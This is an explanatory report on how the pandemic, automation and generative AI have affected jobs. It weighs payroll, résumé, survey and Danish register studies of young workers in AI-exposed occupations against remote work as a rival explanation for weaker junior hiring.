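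Industrial robots also work mainly in factories, while the jobs that Chernoff and Warman were worried about involve close contact with other people. The count of industrial robots excludes ordering kiosks, chatbots and cashless toll systems. IFR tracks professional service robots separately. Their sales rose 24 percent to almost 250,000 in 2025, and nearly half were for transport and logistics. That growth came five years after the first lockdowns, when robots were also better and cheaper, so it is hard to attribute to the pandemic.

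### Labour shortages and rising low pay

Employers were struggling to fill jobs while economists were looking for displaced workers. In June 2021, The Economist reported a record 9.3 million vacancies in the United States, although employment was still 7 million below its pre-pandemic level. Job advertisements in Canada were 20 percent above their pre-pandemic level. Some people were staying out of work to avoid the virus, and others were waiting for jobs that suited them better.

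Wages rose fastest for the lowest-paid workers. David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew called this "the unexpected compression" and found that it reversed about a third of the growth since 1980 in the pay gap between high-paid and low-paid American workers. The gains were largest for young people without a college education, particularly those who changed employers. Restaurants and shops had to pay more to keep workers who could easily find a better job elsewhere.

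This is hard to reconcile with machines replacing low-paid workers on a large scale, which should have made those workers' pay lag behind everyone else's, as it did after the financial crisis. The Economist also calculated that routine jobs made up 41.4 percent of US employment in May 2021, compared with 40.9 percent if their long decline had continued at its earlier pace, a difference it put at about 1 million jobs.

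The result for Australia was slightly different. The Economist scored 335 Australian occupations by how automatable they were and found that the share of workers in vulnerable ones fell from 57 percent in 2019 to 55 percent in 2021. The share was already falling before the pandemic, though The Economist saw signs that the decline had sped up. According to the OECD, total employment had returned to its pre-pandemic level of 13 million by February 2021. At that level, a two-point fall means about 260,000 fewer people in automatable jobs and about as many more in other jobs. Unemployment was nearly as low as before the pandemic, and employers complained of labor shortages even more loudly than in the United States.

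The Australian figures are compatible with faster automation but don't prove it. Closed borders would also have reduced the share of automatable jobs by keeping tourists away from hotels and restaurants. If machines replaced some workers, those workers seem to have found other jobs quickly, since unemployment did not rise.

The same shortages gave employers a stronger reason to automate. In the invented restaurant, raising the cashier's pay from $12 to $15 an hour raises the cost of taking an order to 37.5 cents, above the kiosk's 33 cents, even if nobody is worried about infection. A Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, *The Covid-19 Pandemic Spurred Growth in Automation* (2023), listed workers' greater bargaining power, illness, and pressure to bring supply chains home among the reasons employers were automating. It also found that Black and Hispanic workers were still overrepresented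 in the 30 occupations with the highest estimated risk of automation.

High pay in 2021 is therefore evidence that machines had not yet replaced these workers in large numbers, and also a reason to expect that some employers would try to replace them later. From 2022, rising interest rates made borrowing to buy a kiosk more expensive, which raised R in the cost rule while higher wages were raising W. In Broady and colleagues' high-risk occupations, pay rose and employment fell slightly between 2019 and 2024. Employers may have bought machines because workers had become more expensive, or they may have left jobs unfilled.

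## Payroll, résumé and survey studies of generative AI and jobs

Since ChatGPT's release at the end of the hiring boom, economists have looked for generative AI's effect on jobs in two main ways. Some compare occupations the technology could affect a lot with those it could affect little, and often find that young workers have fared worse in the more exposed jobs. Others compare people and firms that use AI with those that don't, and most find no difference in employment or pay.

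### Scoring exposure to language models

Most comparisons of occupations use a score by Eloundou and colleagues. They asked of each O\*NET task whether a language model could at least halve the time it takes without making the result worse. A task counts in full if a chatbot could do this alone, and half if it would also take extra software built on the model:

exposure = (tasks a chatbot alone speeds up + 0.5 × tasks that also need extra software) ÷ all tasks

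Suppose an occupation has ten tasks. A chatbot alone speeds up four, it speeds up another four only with extra software, and AI does not help with the other two. The occupation's exposure is (4 + 0.5 × 4) ÷ 10, or 0.6. Researchers often use GPT-4's own ratings of what language models can do.

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) averages Eloundou and colleagues' ratings over broad groups of occupations. The averages range from 0.069 for construction and extraction to 0.741 for computing and mathematics. The table compares some of Frey and Osborne's scores with a large payroll study's grouping of occupations into fifths by exposure.

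| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's score | Exposure to language models |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | Highest fifth |
| Bookkeeping clerks | 0.98 | Highest fifth |
| Customer service representatives | 0.55 | Highest fifth |
| Computer programmers | 0.48 | Highest fifth |
| Airline pilots | 0.18 | Middle fifth |
| Software developers, systems software | 0.13 | Highest fifth |

Telemarketers and bookkeepers rank high on both lists because their work follows rules and consists of words and numbers. The lists differ on computer-based jobs that need judgement. Earlier automation mostly took over routine and rule-based work, as Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) point out in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, while generative AI suits language, analysis and creative work.

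Other scores, such as the Copilot score in the Chicago Fed study, are based on what people do with AI. Anthropic matches conversations with its chatbot Claude to tasks and also sorts them by how people work with it. Asking Claude to format a document and taking the result counts as automation, while drafting a marketing plan with it over several rounds counts as augmentation because the person stays involved. Each of these sources covers only one company's product.

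A fixed exposure score also doesn't capture changes in the jobs themselves. Wang and colleagues used a language model to rate the tasks in 9.4 million US job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. Average exposure rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023, about 52 percent of the decline came from employers advertising fewer exposed jobs, 39 percent from changes in the tasks within comparable jobs, and the rest from the two combined. Employers had advertised many exposed jobs at the height of the hiring boom, so the end of the boom may explain some of the drop in those advertisements.

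### Young workers in the payroll records

The best-known evidence that AI is hurting young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They use records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million people in the United States. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and contains 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. They divide workers into six age bands, the youngest 22 to 25, and occupations into fifths by Eloundou and colleagues' score.

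Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. That left young employment in the more exposed jobs about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Workers over 30 show no comparable gap. Total employment in the most exposed fifth grew by 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample, so the records show no general loss of jobs to AI.

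The employment gap between young workers in exposed and unexposed jobs comes from hiring of young people, which fell further in exposed jobs. Departures fell in both kinds of job after 2022, and among young workers they fell at least as much in exposed jobs. Base pay hardly differed between the two, though ADP's figures leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

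The study's November 2025 version became known for a 16 percent decline, and the version before it reported 13 percent. These figures and the current 19 percent do not show a trend, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated the earlier two differently. On the simple measure, the shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025.

The earlier figures came from a regression that allows for shocks to whole firms. In simplified form it is

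ln(expected employment) = firm-by-month effect + firm-by-exposure-group effect + exposure gap

Each observation is the number of workers of a given age in one exposure group at one firm in one month. The firm-by-month effect controls for anything that changes all the firm's jobs in the same proportion, such as a hiring freeze after the firm grew too fast in 2021. The firm-by-exposure-group effect controls for lasting differences, such as a bank always employing more analysts than cleaners. The regression therefore compares the change in exposed jobs with the change in other jobs at the same firm.

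This check has become less convincing. For the 2026 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved the matching between ADP's job codes and the exposure scores, and filled in some of the codes that were missing for about 30 percent of the sample. The table shows the results for workers aged 22 to 25 in log points, which are close to percentages when changes are small.

| Exposure group | August 2025 version | June 2026 data, same rules for including firms | June 2026 data, looser rules |
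|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed fifth | −11.7 | −5.3 | −6.8 |
| Second most exposed fifth | −10.5 | −12.8 | −11.3 |

The −5.3 estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The result for the second most exposed fifth has held up, but that group contains sales managers, lawyers and graphic designers, while customer service representatives and software developers are in the top fifth. Even a solid estimate from this regression would not rule out one effect of the pandemic, because a firm that hired too many programmers in 2021, and later stopped hiring programmers but kept hiring for other jobs, would look the same as a firm replacing programmers with AI.

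### How far the payroll result holds up

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several other explanations. Leaving out computing occupations barely changes the gap between the most and least exposed fifths, and leaving out technology firms reduces it from 19 to 17 percentage points, so the end of the technology boom can't explain most of it. Controlling for remote work and sensitivity to interest rates also changes the gap little, though other economists dispute both conclusions.

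Controlling for education makes more difference. In the sample that goes back to 2018, the gap is 18 points without controls and 9 points after controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation. AI may replace the kind of knowledge that people learn at college, in which case the control removes part of AI's own effect. Or graduates' jobs may have suffered from something else, such as schooling that the pandemic disrupted. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range.

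They also used Anthropic's records to separate automation from augmentation. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percent lower for each standard deviation increase in how far an occupation's Claude use leaned towards automation. Augmentation showed no such relation, and among workers in their forties it was associated with slightly faster employment growth. Interest rates don't easily explain this pattern. The long decline of clerical work is a more plausible explanation, since receptionists and accountants are among the occupations with the most automation. But that decline would have to affect mainly new recruits, as it does when a firm shrinks by not replacing people who leave.

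The payroll sample doesn't represent the whole economy because it has too many large firms and manufacturers and too few shops and restaurants. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources nearly agree for professional services, information and finance, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They differ most for education, health and public administration, where, in the Census survey, young workers in exposed jobs did much better than those in unexposed ones. Changes in how the Census Bureau weighted its 2024 survey may explain part of the difference. Young people may also have found work at firms outside the ADP sample, and if so, the 19 percent figure would overstate the loss.

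### Evidence from résumés and household surveys

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, 2025) compares firms instead of occupations. It combines online résumés with job advertisements and counts a firm as an adopter if it advertised for people with generative-AI skills. Junior employment at adopters fell behind that at other firms. Adopters had slowed their hiring of junior staff but had not laid off more of them, which matches the payroll records.

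Their measure of adoption, job advertisements for AI specialists, is indirect. A firm can give all its staff a chatbot without hiring a specialist, and Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, question how well such advertisements capture the use of tools that need none. Firms that did advertise may also differ from other firms in ways that affect junior hiring. If many were technology firms that had expanded quickly during the pandemic, they had reasons unrelated to AI to hire fewer juniors.

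Dominski and colleagues used the government's monthly household survey, which covers the whole economy. They found an 8 percent fall among workers under 30, compared with 3 to 5 percent over three-year periods ending in 2025. Unemployment did not rise among young people who had worked in these occupations, which again suggests that fewer people were entering them rather than more being pushed out.

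The decline they found was concentrated among young people without a degree. Most of it came from office support and customer service, and little from technical occupations. Graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time jobs in the same exposed occupations. These results do not fit the common account that AI mainly takes jobs from new graduates and junior programmers. The payroll records are partly consistent with them. In occupations with few graduates, the contrast between exposed and unexposed jobs is clearer and extends to workers up to age 30.

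A third source is employers' records in government data. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) cites work by Tucker at the Census Bureau, which found that hiring of early-career workers fell in exposed industries just after ChatGPT's release. After adjustment, some of the trends may have begun before ChatGPT.

### How many people and firms use AI

*The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of about 25,100 people in the United States, conducted in six rounds from December 2024 to March 2026. About 30 percent of workers used generative AI at work in early 2025. By the end of that year the share had reached the mid-to-high 30s, and its growth had slowed.

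AI use rises with education and pay. In December 2024, nearly half of workers with graduate degrees used AI at work, compared with about a fifth of those who had not finished college. The median user used it for five hours a week. In 2025, use was about 40 percent or more in the United States, Britain, Ireland and Australia, and below 25 percent in Italy, Canada and Japan.

Businesses have been slower to rely on AI than to try it. In a 2025 McKinsey survey that Wang and colleagues cite, 23 percent of respondents said their organisations were scaling up AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, in at least one part of the business. Another 39 percent said their organisations were experimenting with them.

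Hartley and colleagues found that groups of occupations with higher exposure scores use AI more, though managers use it more than their scores would suggest and office and administrative workers use it less. Yet Dominski and colleagues found most of the fall in young workers in office work. Something other than AI may have caused much of that fall, or employers may be automating office work without the staff using AI themselves, as when a company puts a chatbot on its website and hires fewer people to answer the phone.

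Hartley and colleagues also compared job advertisements and job losses in more and less exposed occupations. In the more exposed ones, advertisements fell slightly and moves into unemployment rose slightly, but neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. They looked at workers of all ages, so these results are compatible with job losses confined to young workers. American workers are more pessimistic, putting their chance of losing their job to AI within two years at 20 percent on average. Those who use AI at work put it at 25 percent.

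### Users and non-users in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard have the most direct evidence on adoption, because Denmark's statistical office can link survey answers to tax records of each person's pay and hours. Their second survey, in late 2024, drew about 25,000 responses from 7,000 workplaces in the same 11 occupations as the first. According to workers, about 43 percent of employers encouraged chatbots, 21 percent allowed them and 6 percent banned them.

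Workers used chatbots much more where employers encouraged it. Where employers did nothing, 41 percent of workers had used a chatbot at work and 7 percent used one daily. Where employers encouraged chatbots, bought a company version and offered training, 93 percent had used one at work and 28 percent used one daily.

Chatbot users whose employers encouraged them earned about 9 percent more than similar workers who neither used chatbots nor had that encouragement. But this gap existed before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and did not grow afterwards. Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences to rule out average effects on pay or hours of more than 2 percent two years after the release. They found the same for daily users and for people who said they saved more than an hour a day.

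They also found that employment of early-career workers in exposed occupations had declined in Denmark, as in the American payroll records. But the decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't, and neither hiring nor departures had changed more there. If chatbots were replacing these workers where firms used them, early-career employment should have fallen more at the workplaces that encouraged chatbots.

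The one exception was that chatbot users were more likely to have moved to a new occupation, often IT support or clerical work. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes, so the method can detect an effect, but too few people moved to raise average pay.

The Danish records stop in December 2024. Dominski and colleagues date widespread use of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, to January 2025 and widespread use of AI agents to January 2026. The Danish result therefore covers chatbots and provides little evidence about the tools firms have used since.

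### Why the two designs can disagree

Suppose a country has ten call centres, and five give their staff chatbots. Over two years, all ten cut their young staff by 10 percent, while hospitals, where AI can do little, keep theirs. A researcher who compares exposed with unexposed occupations finds a 10 percent loss of young staff, but one who compares the five adopters with the other five call centres finds none.

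AI could have caused all of the job losses. The five centres without chatbots may have stopped hiring because they expected to need fewer people soon, or they may have lost customers to cheaper rivals that used chatbots. AI could equally have caused none of the losses, if every centre had hired too many people during the pandemic and was now letting staff numbers fall. Both explanations fit the same figures, which are similar to those from Denmark.

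Comparing occupations by exposure score also picks up anything else that affected the same occupations at the same time. Exposed jobs are mostly office jobs, which people could do from home, and employers hired heavily for them in 2021. Comparing users with non-users removes these shocks because they affected both groups, but it also removes any effect of AI that reaches non-users. Economists call this the missing intercept. The Danish survey found small effects of this kind. Ten percent of teachers who had never used a chatbot had new work because of AI, mostly dealing with pupils who used it for homework.

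Humlum and Vestergaard argue that the missing part is small. The 11 occupations they studied kept a steady share of about 20 percent of all hours and pay in Denmark, and in their economic model adopters affect other firms only if their own employment or pay changes first. But a steady share can hide losses among young workers, and the model does not cover firms that cut hiring in anticipation of AI's effects. Frank and colleagues describe an experiment that provides some evidence on such cuts. Employers who saw proof of what AI could do came to think more white-collar work could be automated, but they did not change their hiring plans.

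Comparing states is a compromise between the two designs, because a state's figures include both the firms that use AI and the local firms they affect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues grouped US states by how much their residents used Claude. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of jobs fell about 19 percent in the states with the heaviest use, and fell least in the states with the lightest use. This pattern is more consistent with an effect of AI than the Danish comparison is. But the decline was also steepest in the West, at about 21 percent, where much of the technology industry is based and its pandemic boom had just ended.

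## Remote work as a rival explanation for fewer junior jobs

Most jobs that score high on AI exposure are office jobs that people can do from home. Working from home spread in 2020, less than three years before ChatGPT, and some economists argue that it made employers reluctant to hire beginners, who are harder to train remotely. If they are right, researchers who compare exposed and unexposed occupations may attribute job losses to AI that remote work caused. The Census Bureau study *You're (not) Hired* also lists remote work among the possible reasons for weaker early-career hiring in exposed industries.

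### Potential and actual working from home

The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman published the standard index of remote-work suitability in *How Many Jobs Can Be Done at Home?* (2020). The index measures how far an occupation's tasks allow people to work from home, whether or not they do. They counted an occupation as suitable unless answers in O\*NET's worker surveys ruled it out, such as working outdoors every day, wearing protective equipment most of the time, or rating the handling of objects as very important. By this test, people could do 37 percent of US jobs entirely from home, and those jobs paid 46 percent of all wages.

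The index is generous because it counts a job as possible to do from home unless something on the list rules it out. Most teachers' jobs count, and most teachers did work from home in the spring of 2020, but few schools wanted to continue that way. About 35 percent of workers teleworked in May 2020, almost as high as the share of jobs the index counts as possible to do from home.

The remote work that lasted was mostly part-time. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026), in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, cite survey data showing that employees work from home one to two days a week on average. They also cite an estimate that workers in 2024 lived an average of 27 miles from the office, nearly three times as far as in 2019. Remote work also varies within jobs that can be done from home. At the retailer they studied, managers asked software engineers to come in three days a week, but the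 engineers came in 1.9 days on average.

Researchers can measure remote work by what a job allows, what workers report doing, or what employers offer. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) mainly used the share of an occupation's job advertisements in 2021 and 2022 that offered at least some remote or hybrid work. They ranked 683 occupations on this measure and on Eloundou and colleagues' AI exposure score. The rank correlation was 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Software developers, accountants and management consultants rank near the top of both lists, while electricians, janitors and construction labourers rank near the bottom.

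### How a regression on AI exposure absorbs remote work

Economists call a factor a confounder if it affects the outcome and is correlated with the suspected cause. If a regression leaves a confounder out, the estimate is off by an amount that a standard formula gives. This error is omitted-variable bias:

estimate from AI exposure alone = effect of AI + (effect of remote work × slope)

The slope is the average increase in the remote-work score when the AI score rises by one. The bias is zero only if remote work has no effect or the two scores are unrelated.

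The table uses ten invented occupations. AI has no effect on any of them, and remote work lowers the junior share of new hires (the fraction who are early in their careers) by 5 percentage points.

| Invented occupations | Number | Change in junior share (points) |
|---|---|---|
| High AI exposure, remote | 4 | −5 |
| High AI exposure, on site | 1 | 0 |
| Low AI exposure, remote | 1 | −5 |
| Low AI exposure, on site | 4 | 0 |

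The five exposed occupations lose 4 points on average and the other five lose 1, so a regression on AI exposure alone estimates AI's effect at −3 points. The formula gives the same answer. Four fifths of the exposed occupations are remote, compared with one fifth of the others, so the slope is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the estimate is 0 + (−5 × 0.6) = −3.

A regression that includes both scores gives the true effects, −5 for remote work and 0 for AI. This works only because the scores disagree for the two occupations in the middle rows. If every AI-exposed job were remote and every other job on site, no regression could separate the two effects.

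### Separate and joint estimates

Lambert and Schindler applied this reasoning to the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. They used 243 million new hires, which the data company Revelio Labs compiled from online résumés, and 407 million job advertisements. They measured the share of hires that were junior, meaning in the bottom two of Revelio's seven seniority levels, and the share of advertisements that asked for no more than three years' experience.

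In 2019, juniors made up 65 to 69 percent of new hires in the four countries. The share began to drop in late 2022 and fell 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level. In the United States, monthly entry-level hires were 29 percent lower in 2023–25 than in 2017–19, while senior hires were 5 percent higher.

Lambert and Schindler compared the same two periods with difference-in-differences. In simplified form, their equation is

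junior share = b × (remote-work score × after) + c × (AI score × after) + permanent differences + time effect + error

"After" is 1 in 2023–25 and 0 in 2017–19. The coefficients b and c measure how much further the junior share fell in occupations with a score one standard deviation higher. The other terms mean the same as in the equation for Colombia's vacancies. Lambert and Schindler ran the regression with each score separately and then with both. They did this once for occupations within each state and once for occupations within firms.

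| Outcome, in percentage points | Remote work alone | AI alone | Remote work, joint | AI, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior share of hires, by state | −1.69 | −1.34 | −1.42 | −0.41 |
| Junior share of hires, by firm | −1.88 | −1.59 | −1.57 | −0.45 |
| Advertisements for juniors, by state | −1.04 | −0.63 | −1.12 | +0.11 |
| Advertisements for juniors, by firm | −1.29 | −1.03 | −1.17 | −0.15 |

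Taken separately, the remote-work and AI scores each predict a clear decline. When both are included in the same regressions, the remote-work estimates hardly change, but the AI estimates shrink by at least two thirds, and none of them is statistically distinguishable from zero.

Lambert and Schindler's diagnostics imply a correlation of about 0.67 between the two scores in the first row, after all the adjustments. Both scores are in standard deviations, so the slope is also about 0.67. The formula therefore predicts an AI-only estimate of −0.41 + (−1.42 × 0.67), or −1.36, close to the published −1.34. If the joint regression is right, about 70 percent of the apparent AI effect came from remote work.

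The joint estimates do not rule out an AI effect nearly as large as the remote-work effect, because the margin of error around −0.41 runs from about −1.1 to +0.3.

To illustrate the size of the remote-work effect, Lambert and Schindler compare construction carpenters with financial analysts, who are about one standard deviation below and above the average for remote work. By 2025, the share of new hires who were junior rather than senior had fallen roughly 5 percentage points more among analysts than among carpenters. This comparison can't show how much of the overall fall of 8 to 11 points came from remote work, because the method removes the effect of anything that lowered junior hiring in every occupation.

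Lambert and Schindler also matched firms with similar scores for both remote work and AI, then compared those that had advertised any remote job in 2021–22 with those that had not. The junior share of hires later fell 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points further at the firms that had, and the junior share of job advertisements fell further by about as much. This is their best evidence that remote work itself matters, since it compares firms with similar kinds of jobs. But firms that offered remote work in 2021 may also have grown faster in the boom or adopted AI sooner. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) examines the link between remote work and AI adoption. Lambert and Schindler had no equivalent record of which firms used AI.

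### Errors in the AI score

A joint regression can also err in the other direction. Suppose AI is the only cause in the ten invented occupations, and lowers the junior share by 5 points in the five exposed ones. The researcher's AI score wrongly puts one exposed remote occupation in the low group and one unexposed on-site occupation in the high group. The joint regression then estimates an effect of −2.5 points each for AI and remote work, so misclassifying two of the ten occupations makes it attribute half of AI's effect to remote work.

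Lambert and Schindler used simulations to test whether error in the AI score could make the joint regression wrongly attribute the decline to remote work. They assumed that AI had caused the whole decline, added random error to the score and ran the regression 500 times at each level of error. When the error was as large as the signal, the regression misattributed the decline to remote work in 4.8 percent of runs for hires and 2.2 percent for advertisements. They concluded that the AI score would have to be implausibly noisy to produce their results.

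However, they defined misattribution strictly, counting a run only if the remote-work estimate was at least three times the AI estimate and only the remote-work estimate was statistically significant. With equal error and signal, the median estimates for hires were −0.79 for remote work and −0.93 for AI, so almost half the measured effect was attributed to the wrong cause. Random error is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result but could explain a good part of it.

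A second test used three AI scores to correct one another, since their errors presumably differ. The correction roughly doubled the estimate for Eloundou and colleagues' score, from −0.41 to −0.81, and implied that about half of the score's remaining variation was error, which is the worst case in the simulation. For a score based on Claude usage, the corrected AI estimate was −2.64 and statistically significant, and the remote-work estimate shrank to −0.30. For Felten, Raj and Seamans's score, the AI estimate shrank to nearly zero. Lambert and Schindler discount the last two results because they imply impossible values for the share of each score that is signal. The correction is too unstable to support either explanation.

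The choice of remote-work measure matters more. When Lambert and Schindler replaced employers' offers of remote work with Dingel and Neiman's index, AI exposure predicted a smaller junior share of hires in five of six regressions, one of them only marginally significant. In two of the firm-level regressions, the AI estimate was larger than the remote-work estimate, barely with Eloundou and colleagues' score (−1.23 against −1.22) and clearly with Felten, Raj and Seamans's (−1.57 against −0.89). AI may have a real effect that was hidden when remote work was measured by employers' offers. Or Dingel and Neiman's index may be a cruder measure, so that some of the effect of remote work shows up as an effect of AI. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

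Two other checks are also consistent with an effect of AI. In Britain, the AI and remote-work scores both remained significant for hires by state. When Lambert and Schindler left out office and administrative support jobs, the AI estimate for hires by firm went from −0.45 to −1.03, close to the −1.14 for remote work. When they left out any other broad group of occupations instead, the remote-work estimate remained clearly stronger than the AI estimate.

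### Why distance could cost beginners jobs

Lambert and Schindler explain the result with a model in which a junior is partly an investment. Each junior takes up some of a senior colleague's time and may later become a senior. In simplified notation, the value of one worker to the firm is

V_S = (M − w_S) / (r + d_S)

V_J = (Y − φM − w_J + λV_S) / (r + λ + d_J)

V_S and V_J are the values of a senior and a junior. M is what a senior produces in a year, Y is what a junior produces before the cost of supervision, and w is the wage. φ is the fraction of a senior's time that a junior uses, λ is the yearly rate at which juniors become seniors, d is the rate at which workers leave, and r is the interest rate. If juniors and seniors cost the same to recruit, the junior share of hiring is V_J / (V_J + V_S).

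In an invented example, a senior produces $120,000 a year and earns $100,000. With an interest rate of 5 percent and a leaving rate of 15 percent, a senior's value to the firm, V_S, is $20,000 / 0.20, or $100,000. A junior produces $80,000, earns $45,000 and uses a fifth of a senior's time, which costs $24,000 in lost output. With a promotion rate of 25 percent and a leaving rate of 20 percent, a junior's value, V_J, is ($11,000 + $25,000) / 0.50, or $72,000, and juniors make up 42 percent of hires.

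Now the team works from home, the junior takes up a quarter of a senior's time, and the promotion rate drops to 20 percent. V_J becomes ($5,000 + $20,000) / 0.45, or about $55,600, and the junior share falls to 36 percent. The firm still gains from hiring juniors, but less than before.

The model also predicts a wider gap between senior and junior starting pay. Lambert and Schindler found that the gap grew by about 6 percent for each standard deviation of remote-work exposure, though the data provider had estimated some of the salaries. According to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young* (2026), the economist Joshua Mask found that new workers in occupations exposed to remote work earn less than those in other occupations, and that AI exposure has no consistent negative effect.

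Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais have direct evidence on training from their study of software engineers at a large American online retailer from 2019 to 2024. Colleagues there must review an engineer's code before it goes live, and their written comments are a record of how much they teach. Before the pandemic, some teams sat together, while others were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart. Engineers whose teams sat together received 23.9 percent more comments.

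Engineers who sat near their teammates had received more feedback than those who didn't, but most of that lead disappeared when the offices closed in 2020 and everyone was equally far apart. The difference-in-differences estimate is that losing proximity reduced feedback by 18.3 percent, or about one and a half comments per program. Young and newly hired engineers lost the most. Even one distant colleague reduced feedback among the teammates who still sat together, probably because the whole team moved its meetings online.

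After the retailer asked engineers to work in the office three days a week, those whose teams sat together became 1.4 percentage points less likely than those on scattered teams to introduce serious bugs. Such bugs affected 3.5 percent of programs. Less experienced and younger engineers improved by about twice the average. But senior engineers wrote less code when they sat near their colleagues, as the model's φ implies.

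The retailer hired older engineers while its offices were closed and went back to younger ones when they reopened. This alone could reflect the hiring boom and its end. But Emanuel and the same co-authors report in *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (2026), a post for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, that the retailer went on hiring more experienced people for scattered teams after the reopening. A general change in the market for engineers would have affected teams that worked together as well as scattered ones.

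This is good evidence that distance weakens training, though it comes from one company in a trade where people do much of their teaching in writing. The loss could be larger or smaller in a job where juniors learn by listening to a colleague on the phone.

### The estimate of 64 percent

Emanuel and colleagues then found in national data that unemployment among college graduates under 29 rose from an average of 3.1 percent in 2017–19 to 3.7 percent in 2022–25, while the rate for older graduates fell from 1.9 to 1.8 percent. They divided occupations into those suited to remote work, such as software engineering, and others, such as mechanical engineering. In the remote-suitable occupations, unemployment rose by almost one percentage point among young graduates between 2017–19 and 2022–24 and fell slightly among older workers. In the other occupations, the unemployment gap between young and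 old widened in 2020 but soon returned to its earlier level.

Emanuel and colleagues calculate that remote work explains 64 percent of the rise in unemployment among young graduates, because many of them work in occupations suited to it. They call the figure back-of-the-envelope. The whole rise was only about 0.6 percentage points, so remote work would account for roughly 0.4 points, or four in every 1,000 young graduates in the labour force.

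The estimate assumes that only remote work hurt young people in these occupations more than their older colleagues. Emanuel and colleagues rule out AI as the main cause because the gap opened before AI spread and remains when they hold AI exposure constant. They do not rule out the end of the technology boom as directly. If software firms responded to a downturn by cancelling graduate recruitment, the gap in remote-suitable jobs would widen even with everyone working in an office.

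One reader of the New York Fed post suggested that experienced workers had taken the remote jobs because they liked remote work, leaving fewer for beginners. Emanuel and her co-authors replied that people seldom change occupation and that the share of the labour force in occupations suited to remote work has barely changed.

Unemployment is also an incomplete measure for beginners. The government's household survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so it leaves a graduate who has never had a job out of both groups of occupations.

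### What remains of the AI estimate after remote-work controls

Dominski and colleagues tested the remote-work explanation on the same household survey, which since October 2022 has asked people whether they worked at home for pay and for how many hours. They added several remote-work controls to the regression behind their estimate of an 8 percent fall in workers under 30 between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026. The table gives the results in log points per standard deviation of the rise in AI exposure, with 95 percent margins of error.

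| Control for remote work | Change in workers under 30 | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −8.2 | −12.0 to −4.4 |
| Change in the share who telework | −7.6 | −11.5 to −3.7 |
| Share who teleworked at the start | −5.7 | −10.9 to −0.4 |
| Share at the start and its change | −4.7 | −10.2 to +0.8 |
| Share of hours at home at the start and its change | −4.4 | −9.7 to +0.9 |
| Share at the start, its change, and Dingel and Neiman's index | −5.1 | −10.5 to +0.3 |

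Dominski and colleagues also report that controlling for Dingel and Neiman's index alone leaves the estimate unchanged. At least half of the decline remains under every set of controls. But the margin of error includes zero for three of the five estimates with controls, so the survey can't rule out that remote work explains the whole decline.

Some of the lost precision is unavoidable, because the remote-work measures are correlated with one another and with AI exposure. Dominski and colleagues add that controlling for remote work may remove part of AI's effect. AI could change how many people work from home, for instance if a company automates the calls that its home-based staff used to answer.

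In a separate placebo test, Dominski and colleagues compared late 2021 to autumn 2022 with the same quarters three years earlier. Remote work had been common for about two years by the later period, so if it had been keeping young people out of the jobs that AI would later affect most, the comparison should have shown some decline. The estimate was −0.7, with a margin of error from about −4.7 to +3.3.

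Remote work's effect on junior hiring could have been delayed for two reasons. Employers were less selective during the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, which may have postponed the effect. Firms may also have waited to change their hiring until they knew that remote work would last, which Lambert and Schindler suggest became clear only in 2022 and 2023. Both reasons are plausible, but a delayed effect of remote work would be hard to distinguish by timing from an effect of AI.

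Recent trends somewhat favour AI as the explanation. According to Lambert and Schindler, the share of advertisements offering remote work has been broadly stable since 2022, while the share of US firms using AI has risen several-fold. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that the gap in its payroll study, which changed little after a control for remote work, kept widening until mid-2026. Remote work could still widen the gap for a while without spreading further, because a firm that has cut its yearly hiring of beginners will have fewer young staff each year until its workforce has turned over.

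### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measure remote work differently. Lambert and Schindler's main result uses the remote work that employers offered in job advertisements, while Dominski and colleagues used workers' reports and Dingel and Neiman's index. When they controlled for that index, both teams found that AI exposure still predicted worse outcomes for beginners, except in some of Lambert and Schindler's regressions. The choice of AI exposure score matters less to the disagreement. Dominski and colleagues found an even larger decline, 10.3 log points, when they used Eloundou and colleagues' score instead of their own, although they did not combine that score with the remote-work controls.

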